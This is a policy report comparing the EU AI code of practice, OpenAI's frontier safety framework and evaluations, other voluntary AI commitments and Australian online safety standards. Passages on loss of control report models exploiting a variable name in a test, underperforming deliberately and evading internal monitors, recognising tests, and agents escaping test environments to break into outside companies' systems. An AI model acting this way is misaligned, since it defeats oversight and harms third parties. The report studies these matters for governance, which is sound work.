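| CBRN | Two thresholds for biology and chemistry; nuclear and radiological risks under research | Three tiers, with much the same thresholds | Eight current biology tests, plus outside tests; rated "High" |
| Cyber offence | Two thresholds | Three tiers, with much the same thresholds | Benchmarks, attacks on real software and outside tests; rated "Critical" |
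| Loss of control | Two thresholds for AI self-improvement; deception and self-replication under research | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Self-improvement tests, rated below "High"; tests of alignment and monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion removed | Listed, without tiers | No public threshold to compare results with |

The code has changed little that an outsider can see for biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI's second tier for biology repeats almost word for word the "High" threshold of April 2025, which describes a model that gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat. The third tier repeats "Critical". OpenAI calls the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document lowers the bar for severe harm from thousands of deaths or grave injuries to more than 50 deaths, but this probably makes little difference to the tests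 because the capability thresholds are unchanged.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are in the same mandatory category as biological ones, but OpenAI has no tier for them in either document. It explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A mandatory risk can evidently go largely unmeasured, even in a category that firms test thoroughly.

### The return of manipulation

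OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories on 15 April 2025, five weeks after the chairs kept manipulation on the mandatory list in the code's third draft. The company would now track only risks that met five criteria. One was that the risk be "measurable", meaning that OpenAI could build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its framework because it reserved the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and because it thought persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It did not attribute the removal to difficulty of measurement, and in 2024 it had compared its o1 model's arguments with ones people had posted on a Reddit debating forum and rated the risk as medium. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal, while other experts praised the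 framework's clearer risk categories.

After signing the code, OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. But it defined no tiers for manipulation, called its approach "exploratory" and wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. According to CSET, the code calls for measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follows the code closely. Its imaginary developer always assesses all four specified risks and defines tiers for each. OpenAI's public summary falls short of this, although the full framework may contain tiers that the summary leaves out.

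OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before release. This is partly right, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, an audience and a way to reach it, none of which exist in a laboratory conversation. However, OpenAI can only monitor its own services, and it can only find a campaign that has already begun. Cyberattacks also depend on things missing from the laboratory, such as the attacker's tools and targets, yet OpenAI still tests for them before release.

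Other signatories made different choices. Anthropic left persuasion out of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 because it didn't think the capability was well enough understood. Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the final code was published. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The timing suggests that the code contributed to the decision, but the company's researchers had published work on harmful persuasion by AI in 2024, so it might have added the threshold anyway.

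The code's influence is easier to trace at OpenAI. Its May 2026 document also serves as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, but that law doesn't list manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the document's entry on manipulation almost certainly comes from the code. The code therefore seems to have made OpenAI write about a risk it had taken off its list. There is much less evidence that the code made OpenAI measure the risk, because the entry has no threshold and outsiders can't tell what test result would delay a release.

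### What a biology test costs

Most of the published evidence on biological weapons comes from question sets. OpenAI uses four to judge whether a model could help a beginner, and for most of them it sets the threshold at the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of the others. (For the tacit-knowledge questions it uses the experts' most common answers.)

| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
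|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. On the tacit-knowledge questions, this scoring choice alone raises Astra's score from well below the threshold to well above it. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology questions, excludes refused questions and reported a score of 57.8% on the virology questions for a pre-release version. Neither method is unreasonable, but readers comparing companies' scores need to know which method each company used.

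The main expense is hiring experts to write the questions and set the baseline. The firm can then run the same test on every new model. The questions become less useful as models improve, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four sets because models may have reached the ceiling on them.

Tests can also have flaws that don't show up in a percentage score. In another biology test, the model had to pick out the working proteins from a group of five without being told how many worked. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions had worked out that there was only one, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". Astra still scored zero, and OpenAI is retiring the test. The code requires firms to hand over sample transcripts, which could help the AI Office catch this kind of mistake.

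Even a flawless quiz can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot would succeed in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to AI models and the rest only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

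That is no significant difference, but it is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Suppose AI help really doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

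*n = 7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.06² ≈ 350*

people. That makes 700 novices with laboratory space and supervision, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their results also came out about six months after the work ended, by which time companies had released newer models.

No firm could run such a trial for every release, and the code doesn't require one. A few trials could still show how far the quizzes can be trusted. OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies might change its conclusion and describes its "High" rating as a precaution. Firms measured this catastrophic risk before the code and still do, but they routinely use only quizzes, whose connection to the harm remains uncertain.

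Cyber tests are more realistic. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no hints. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI let the model run up to 64 sub-agents, and the two teams may have chosen different targets, which could explain the disagreement. The disagreement matters because the "Critical" threshold concerns hardened targets.

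In April 2025 OpenAI promised to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It released Astra with strengthened safeguards, which may well satisfy that promise, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were adequate, and the code also leaves that judgement to the firm.

### Loss of control gets harder to measure

The frameworks changed more for loss of control than for biology or cyberattack. In April 2025, OpenAI's only loss-of-control thresholds were for AI self-improvement, and it treated deception and self-replication as research topics. Its 2026 tiers also cover autonomy and the ability to evade monitoring. The code may have caused this change, but California's law also covers models that escape their developer's control, so the change can't be attributed to the code alone.

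The self-improvement tests produce clear numbers. In one, a model must find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the "High" threshold. The numbers for the other parts of loss of control are harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as its predecessor's. A few days after publishing the result, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, partly because models can recognise tests.

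When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's second tier describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". Whether Astra has reached that tier depends on what "reliably" means, and an official who disagreed with OpenAI would have no numerical threshold to cite.

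METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that even the well-defined part of the problem is becoming expensive. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would reach

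*27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours,*

or nearly seven working weeks. Somebody has to design tasks that long and find skilled people to attempt them, or there is no human time to compare the model with. Models are also improving at tasks without a checkable answer, which are hard to score at any length. And a time horizon measures only what a model can do, while loss of control also depends on what it tends to do when nobody has asked.

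Some realistic tests in 2026 led to intrusions into outside systems. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model had guessed credentials, which it treated as within the scope of the test. A firm that tests thoroughly for cyber risk therefore also has to pay for containment. The incidents also provided evidence about control that no benchmark had supplied.

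### Outside assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

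Both arrangements give outsiders deeper access than the code, under which they mostly get to test a model. Someone with an employee's access may also see how staff handle a worrying result. Such access is considerably more than OpenAI promised in May, when it wrote only that it "may" seek input from external experts. OpenAI was already doing more than that wording promised, since SecureBio and Irregular both tested Astra.

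It's less clear that the agreements go further than the code in the range of risks they cover. The code's requirement normally covers every systemic risk, including manipulation, and an assessor who studies deception doesn't fill a gap on election interference, even with excellent access. The companies also chose the assessors and agreed the terms with them. The European Commission is still working with experts on how independent and qualified an external evaluator must be under the code, so nobody can yet check these agreements against a finished standard.

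### The AI Office starts asking questions

Until August 2026, the AI Office supervised providers through informal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after its formal powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can now demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out the procedure, including how providers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

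The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. His firm represents providers, and he found the earlier supervision "very cooperative". The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

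The hacking incidents led the European Commission to take a harsher tone. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Commissioner Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office had judged insufficient.

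The outcome of the investigation of the two companies may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers think such testing falls under the Act's research exemption. The Commission's guidelines support a wider reading of the Act, since they start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of its main training run and require providers to assess risk continuously from then on. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a deeper problem, that lawmakers assumed a model's risks would stay fairly stable once it was on the market, and warns that the discretion left to providers could weaken the limits on agents.

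The enforcement steps reported up to early December have gone no further than requests for information. Staffing may be one constraint. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Article 56 requires the Office to encourage reviews of the code, but the Commission has not published a revised version.

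Because the model reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell how often firms have skipped external evaluation by declaring a model similarly safe, whether any firm has selected discrimination as an additional risk, or whether the Office has rejected an evaluation as too weak. A firm might have done far more than it published, or the Office might have accepted a poor report.

The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in mid-2026, left the Office's powers over general-purpose models in place, but it still affects what gets measured. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The product tests that the chairs relied on when they took discrimination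 off the mandatory list will therefore start sixteen months later than planned. The Act has, however, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content since 2 December 2026. The code's drafters had left such content among the examples of risks to consider.

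## What do other jointly drafted AI commitments require?

Outsiders can't read the reports that signatories send to the AI Office, but they have had longer to study other promises AI companies have made to governments. Four texts are similar enough to the AI code to compare with it.

| Text | Risks it names | Testing it requires | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattack; tool use; self-replication; bias and discrimination | Red-teaming by the company and by independent experts | What companies publish about their models |
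| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Severe" risks, which each company specifies | Risk assessment under the company's own safety framework | Whether the framework exists and what it promises |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023, with reports since 2025 | Much the same as the White House list, plus threats to democratic values | Internal and independent external testing | Companies' answers to 39 questions |
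| EU marking and labelling code, 2026 | Deception by AI-generated content | Marks that a machine can detect | Whether a given image or text carries a mark or label |

Red-teaming is another name for adversarial testing.

### Discrimination on the White House list

Seven companies accepted the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the wording. The companies promised that their red-teaming would give "significant attention" to weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and to "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

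Google and Microsoft were among the first seven companies to make the White House commitments. Less than two years later, they lobbied to make discrimination an optional risk in the AI code. Only the AI code was backed by law, so this reversal is consistent with the idea that firms resist legal exposure more than testing. But the code's second draft would also have required a full risk assessment, whereas the White House asked only for attention to bias during red-teaming.

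The commitments don't specify how much red-teaming is enough or what result should stop a release. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a new model as powerful as GPT-4 without following the commitments. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

The evidence about who wrote the text is indirect. According to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the president and vice-president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the White House then held a cybersecurity meeting at the companies' request. In FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, Meta's Nick Clegg describes a "White House-led process", and Microsoft's Brad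 Smith says the commitments build on earlier government work. Both men had some reason to credit the government, since a president's request makes a promise sound weightier. The meetings show that four companies had access before the text was published, but not what they changed.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on a passage of the text. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item required. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

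| Commitment | Average score | Where the evidence would usually be |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Public tools and industry standards |
| Public reporting | 64% | Model documentation |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Papers and descriptions of teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Membership of forums and agreements |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Write-ups of tests, if the company publishes them |
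| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Announcements of projects and training schemes |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% | Public bounty programmes |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Mostly inside the company |

The last row has two figures because the study's text and table differ on Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies with no evidence, while the table shows it with full marks.

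The pattern is clearer for individual items. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. Seven showed that they red-teamed their models internally. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list, and they were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

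It would be easy to conclude that companies neglect the security of their weights. But a company earns a point only if it both does something and publishes proof, so roughly

*score = share of companies that acted × share of those that published proof*

A score of 17% could mean that 17% of companies protect their weights properly and all of them publish the evidence, or that 85% do and only one in five publishes it. The second reading is plausible because the weights are among a company's most valuable assets, and a detailed account of their protection might help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each security item has been met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. Some of the sixteen companies also do little model development, and so have few weights to protect.

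The score for third-party reporting is harder to excuse. Companies promised to offer bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems, and a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies still scored zero. Salesforce, for example, pointed to its bug bounty programme but didn't say that the programme covers its AI systems. A company that documented no such programme probably didn't have one, or had one that few people could use.

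Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but many of them make no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, the highest average for any commitment. A company earns a point for adopting a watermarking method, whether or not the watermark survives when someone crops the image.

Vague wording was also a problem. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have refused the point, and the commitment is too vague to determine which score is right.

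The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better, as one would expect if the White House had started from the practices of the companies it consulted. But Inflection, also in the first group, scored only 37%. The other six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, and may have scored higher simply because they publish more.

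### The Seoul promise to publish

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are narrower. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. In that framework, it would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and choose its own tests. It also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model that it couldn't keep below those thresholds.

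Several leading companies had already begun to publish such policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A forum post from the time, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, summarizes the text as a commitment to write responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's name for its framework, and lists similar documents from OpenAI and Google. The commitment therefore required little extra work from those three companies. The copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also includes a list of current best practices that closely follows the White House commitments.

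None of this establishes that companies wrote the text, since officials can copy a published policy without help. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels the text as proposed by a private-sector company, but according to its summary, the British and South Korean governments announced it. A database label is weak evidence of whether companies wrote it.

Because the promise was to publish, anyone could check on the due date whether it had been kept. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories that February and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes four organisations that joined later. Of the twenty on the list, twelve had published a framework and six had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had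 summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Mistral has signed both the Seoul commitments and the AI code but has published no framework. It may have sent one to the AI Office in confidence, as the AI code allows. That would rebut a claim that it does nothing about severe risks, but not a claim that it broke its Seoul promise to publish one.

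A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion.

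| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The medians partly reflect a high standard, since few young industries would score well in a comparison with nuclear power. The ceilings are more informative. Companies can copy governance arrangements from banks or airlines, such as an executive responsible for risk, and at least one AI developer has described such a role in detail. But on risk analysis, even the best clauses from all twelve frameworks combined score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

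The frameworks concentrate on a few known dangers, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones. The frameworks also cover loss of control, but the mitigations they describe for it are mostly research the companies intend to do. Like the AI code, the frameworks list catastrophic risks, but they are vague about how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a company's score depends on how well its framework is drafted and may not match how careful the company is.

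### A broader index, with the same blind spot

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than any single set of commitments. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, including whether each company had signed the AI code and published a framework under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. That category covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

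That order could mean that companies talk more than they prepare, or that talking is easier to grade. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, so two companies with the same grade may have different failings. The index also records whether companies have endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still reject that policy.

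The Future of Life Institute didn't grade companies on how well they protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues did, and gave most companies a zero. Neither ranking measures how secure the weights are, since a company with poor defences loses no points in the Institute's ranking, and one with excellent but secret defences loses points in Wang and colleagues'.

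Five of the nine companies also answered a questionnaire, which can reveal practices they don't advertise. OpenAI, for example, said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although it had signed the AI code, which requires such reports. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for information sharing, partly because of its agreement with the US government's AI safety institute. Agreeing to give officials access to a model is a form of information sharing, but it doesn't commit a company to report a serious incident.

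### Hiroshima's open questions

The G7 governments adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023. Its 11 actions range from identifying risks to marking AI-generated content. The companies' part in writing the code isn't well documented, but their part in designing its reporting framework is. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the framework and was "informed by leading AI developers" when designing it, according to OECD's *G7 reporting framework* (2025). Seventeen organisations joined the task force that advised on the framework, and the OECD ran a pilot in summer 2024.

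*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports. Companies answer 39 open questions in as much detail as they like, and the reports run from 9 to 60 pages. Many of the questions are about whether an organisation does something, so a company can truthfully answer yes, add a link and stop. The reports describe plenty of red-teaming but rarely give an error rate or a benchmark score. Most don't clearly separate what a company already does from what it plans to do. Thirteen of the 24 cover company-wide policy, ten mix policy with particular models, and only one is mainly about models, so readers can hardly compare how different models were tested.

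The open format makes sense because the framework has to suit a three-person consultancy as well as a developer of frontier models, and a compulsory figure for biological testing would be absurd for most of those who file. But some participants also dislike being compared. A proposal by researchers at the University of Tokyo to score or rank the reports met objections. Bogen and colleagues think companies may resist comparison if it would expose gaps in their practice. They recommend adding some quantitative measures and stating which parts of a report have been audited.

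Fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped design the questions filed a report. Among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed one. The OECD has since introduced a second version of the reporting framework, described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, to attract a wider range of organisations. The wider range may make it harder to agree on common figures.

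### Can a code set a detection rate?

AI-generated images should be easier to test for than loss of control. A tester can make a thousand marked images, crop and compress them as users would, and count how many a detector still recognises. If immature science was the only reason drafters left numbers out of the AI code, the EU's marking and labelling code would be a good place to include some.

The Commission published the final code of practice on labelling AI content on 10 June 2026, after drafting that began in late 2025. Six independent experts developed it with outside input, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice*. Companies therefore didn't write it, and any influence they had would have to be traced through the drafts, as with the AI code. The labelling code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, whose transparency duties took effect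 on 2 August. Providers must mark their systems' output so that machines can detect it, and deployers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest.

The European Commission promises "practical steps" in its announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but gives no minimum detection rate. This omission doesn't show that the drafters considered a target and dropped it, because an official announcement would probably leave out a technical threshold anyway.

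A useful target would need more than one number. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 1% of photographs (both figures are invented). A platform runs it on a million images:

| Share that is AI-generated | AI images flagged | Photographs flagged by mistake | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The same detector is helpful on the first platform and wrong more often than right on the second. A code would therefore have to limit false alarms as well as misses, and specify the test conditions. Otherwise a provider could report 99% for untouched images even if a screenshot removes the mark.

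Even a well-designed rate would measure marking rather than deception, because people can make deepfakes with tools that add no mark, and viewers may ignore a label or believe the video despite it. But outsiders could repeat the test without the provider's help, which they cannot do for the security of model weights. A rate could also matter to companies that never sign the code, since Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50.

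## Do rules written without the firms measure different things?

The AI code and the platform codes name serious harms, leave most of the testing methods to the firms and rarely set a number for how good a test must be. Joint drafting is only one possible cause. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to write a sensible target for loss of control, in which case a regulator working alone would leave it out too. Or perhaps firms get what they want through ordinary lobbying, without helping to draft the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes regulatory capture as affecting legislatures as well as agencies. Capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than the regulator and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions whether or not firms help write the rules.

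The ideal test would compare two versions of the same rule, one written with the firms and one without them, all else equal. Australia has come fairly close to this.

### Two rejected codes in Australia

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their own members. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can refuse to register a code that lacks "appropriate community safeguards" and write a binding standard instead. In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for codes on the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content, in eight parts of the industry. The associations sent drafts in November, received her objections in February 2023 and sent new versions in March. On 31 May, she accepted five of the codes and postponed a decision on the one for search engines. She rejected the other two,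 one covering email, messaging, dating services and online games, and the other covering apps, websites and online storage.

The main dispute was over "known" child abuse material, meaning images and videos that an expert organisation has already verified. Services find copies of it by hash matching, in which software turns each image into a digital fingerprint and checks it against a database. eSafety's *Draft Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2023) gives the false alarm rate of one common tool, PhotoDNA, as one in 50 billion. At that rate, a service that checked a billion images a day would wrongly flag one about every 50 days. More than 200 organisations already used the tool, according to eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023).

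Few safety obligations are easier to test than this one, yet the associations left whole types of service out of it:

| Service | Industry's draft, March 2023 | Regulator's draft, November 2023 | Binding standard, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online file and photo storage | No duty to detect known material | Must detect it if technically feasible | Must detect it if technically feasible and reasonably practicable |
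| Email | No duty | Must detect it if technically feasible | Must detect it if technically feasible and reasonably practicable |
| End-to-end encrypted messaging, which only sender and recipient can read | Exempt | Must detect it if technically feasible | The same, but need not weaken its encryption |

eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) records that the regulator had asked for a detection duty on storage services. The associations replied that they couldn't agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". Privacy is a serious objection, since people keep family photographs and medical documents in online storage. But some of the main storage services were already using hash matching, so for them neither privacy nor the cost of the tool can fully explain the refusal.

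Legal exposure fits the evidence better. The associations' first draft on messaging, from November 2022, fell short of voluntary principles that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed. eSafety pointed out that those principles included combating new abuse material as well as known material. The companies had therefore promised more in unenforceable principles than their associations offered in rules backed by fines. Part of the difference may be that the associations also have to satisfy members that never endorsed the principles.

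Even the industry-drafted code for apps and websites, which the regulator rejected, required the riskiest services, such as pornography sites, to detect known abuse material. eSafety's *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* explains that the social media code, which industry also wrote and the regulator accepted, has the same requirement. Joint drafting can evidently produce a firm detection duty when the regulator can reject the draft.

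### What the regulator added and gave up

The main change made by the regulator, eSafety, was to extend the detection duty to storage, email and encrypted services. It also closed a loophole in the industry's code, which would have excused a storage service from enforcing its own rules if the service considered itself unable to review the reported material. eSafety worried that firms would judge whether they could review material by how they had set up their services, and then never change the set-up.

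Messaging services with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also run a programme to develop better detection. eSafety's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) requires spending that will "effectively address the need", but doesn't specify an amount. The regulator can also enforce a standard faster than a code, because it can act on a breach immediately instead of first having to direct the firm to comply.

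The regulator consulted on its drafts from November 2023. It received 51 written submissions and held two roundtables, one for industry and one for civil society and academics, according to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). It then made several concessions:

- A messaging or storage service need not use a detection system if doing so isn't "reasonably practicable". Cost and business model count towards this, but they aren't enough by themselves.
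- No service has to build in a systemic weakness or make its encryption less effective.
- Messaging services report on compliance when the regulator asks, instead of every year.
- Developers of generative AI models that other firms build on have lighter duties for now.

A service that relies on one of the first two exceptions must take "appropriate alternative action", such as scanning usernames and the messages that users report. It must also justify its choice if the regulator asks.

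The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia online safety regulator relaxes rules to detect child abuse terror content* (2024) reproduces part of a press report from the day of registration, which called the rules "watered down" after Apple and others warned of mass surveillance. That description is a little unfair to the encryption exception, which mostly formalized what the regulator had said during the consultation, that it didn't expect companies to break encryption. The other concessions were substantive, and the companies obtained them without helping to draft the rules.

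Some changes made the standards stricter. For example, a high-risk service must have a different person review a complaint if the user disputes the outcome. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2024) also lists new figures that a messaging service must supply on request, including the number of complaints about its compliance.

The draft standard required websites where people share AI models made by others to report how many of those models could foreseeably be used to generate child abuse or terrorist material. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) explains that sites said they couldn't identify these models. The final standard instead requires each site to report how many models it found to be breaking its terms of use.

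Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, 200 of them capable of producing such material, and its staff find 15. Under the draft, the site should have reported close to 200, but under the final standard it reports only the 15 it found. If it then halves its review team and finds only eight, the reported figure improves although the danger is the same. The platforms made much the same substitution in the disinformation code, where they reported their own actions and left measuring the spread of disinformation for later. In Australia, the regulator had sole authority over the text but still made the substitution because firms told it, perhaps correctly, that the draft's measure was infeasible.

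The final standards also set no minimum detection rate, and eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content* confirms that they prescribe no particular technology. Messaging services must "disrupt" and "deter" the spread of new abuse material, which is not yet in any fingerprint database, but they can largely choose how. The regulator put its firmest duty where a mature tool existed, as one would expect if the difficulty of measurement shapes rules regardless of who writes them.

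Australia is still an imperfect test. The regulator built on the industry's rejected drafts, so parts of the standards keep the firms' categories and definitions. It also wrote standards only for the two sections of the industry whose codes it found inadequate, and standards for the other six would probably have differed less from the industry's text. The industry drafted its codes under the threat of a standard from the start, so even the rejected codes may have been stricter than freely negotiated ones.

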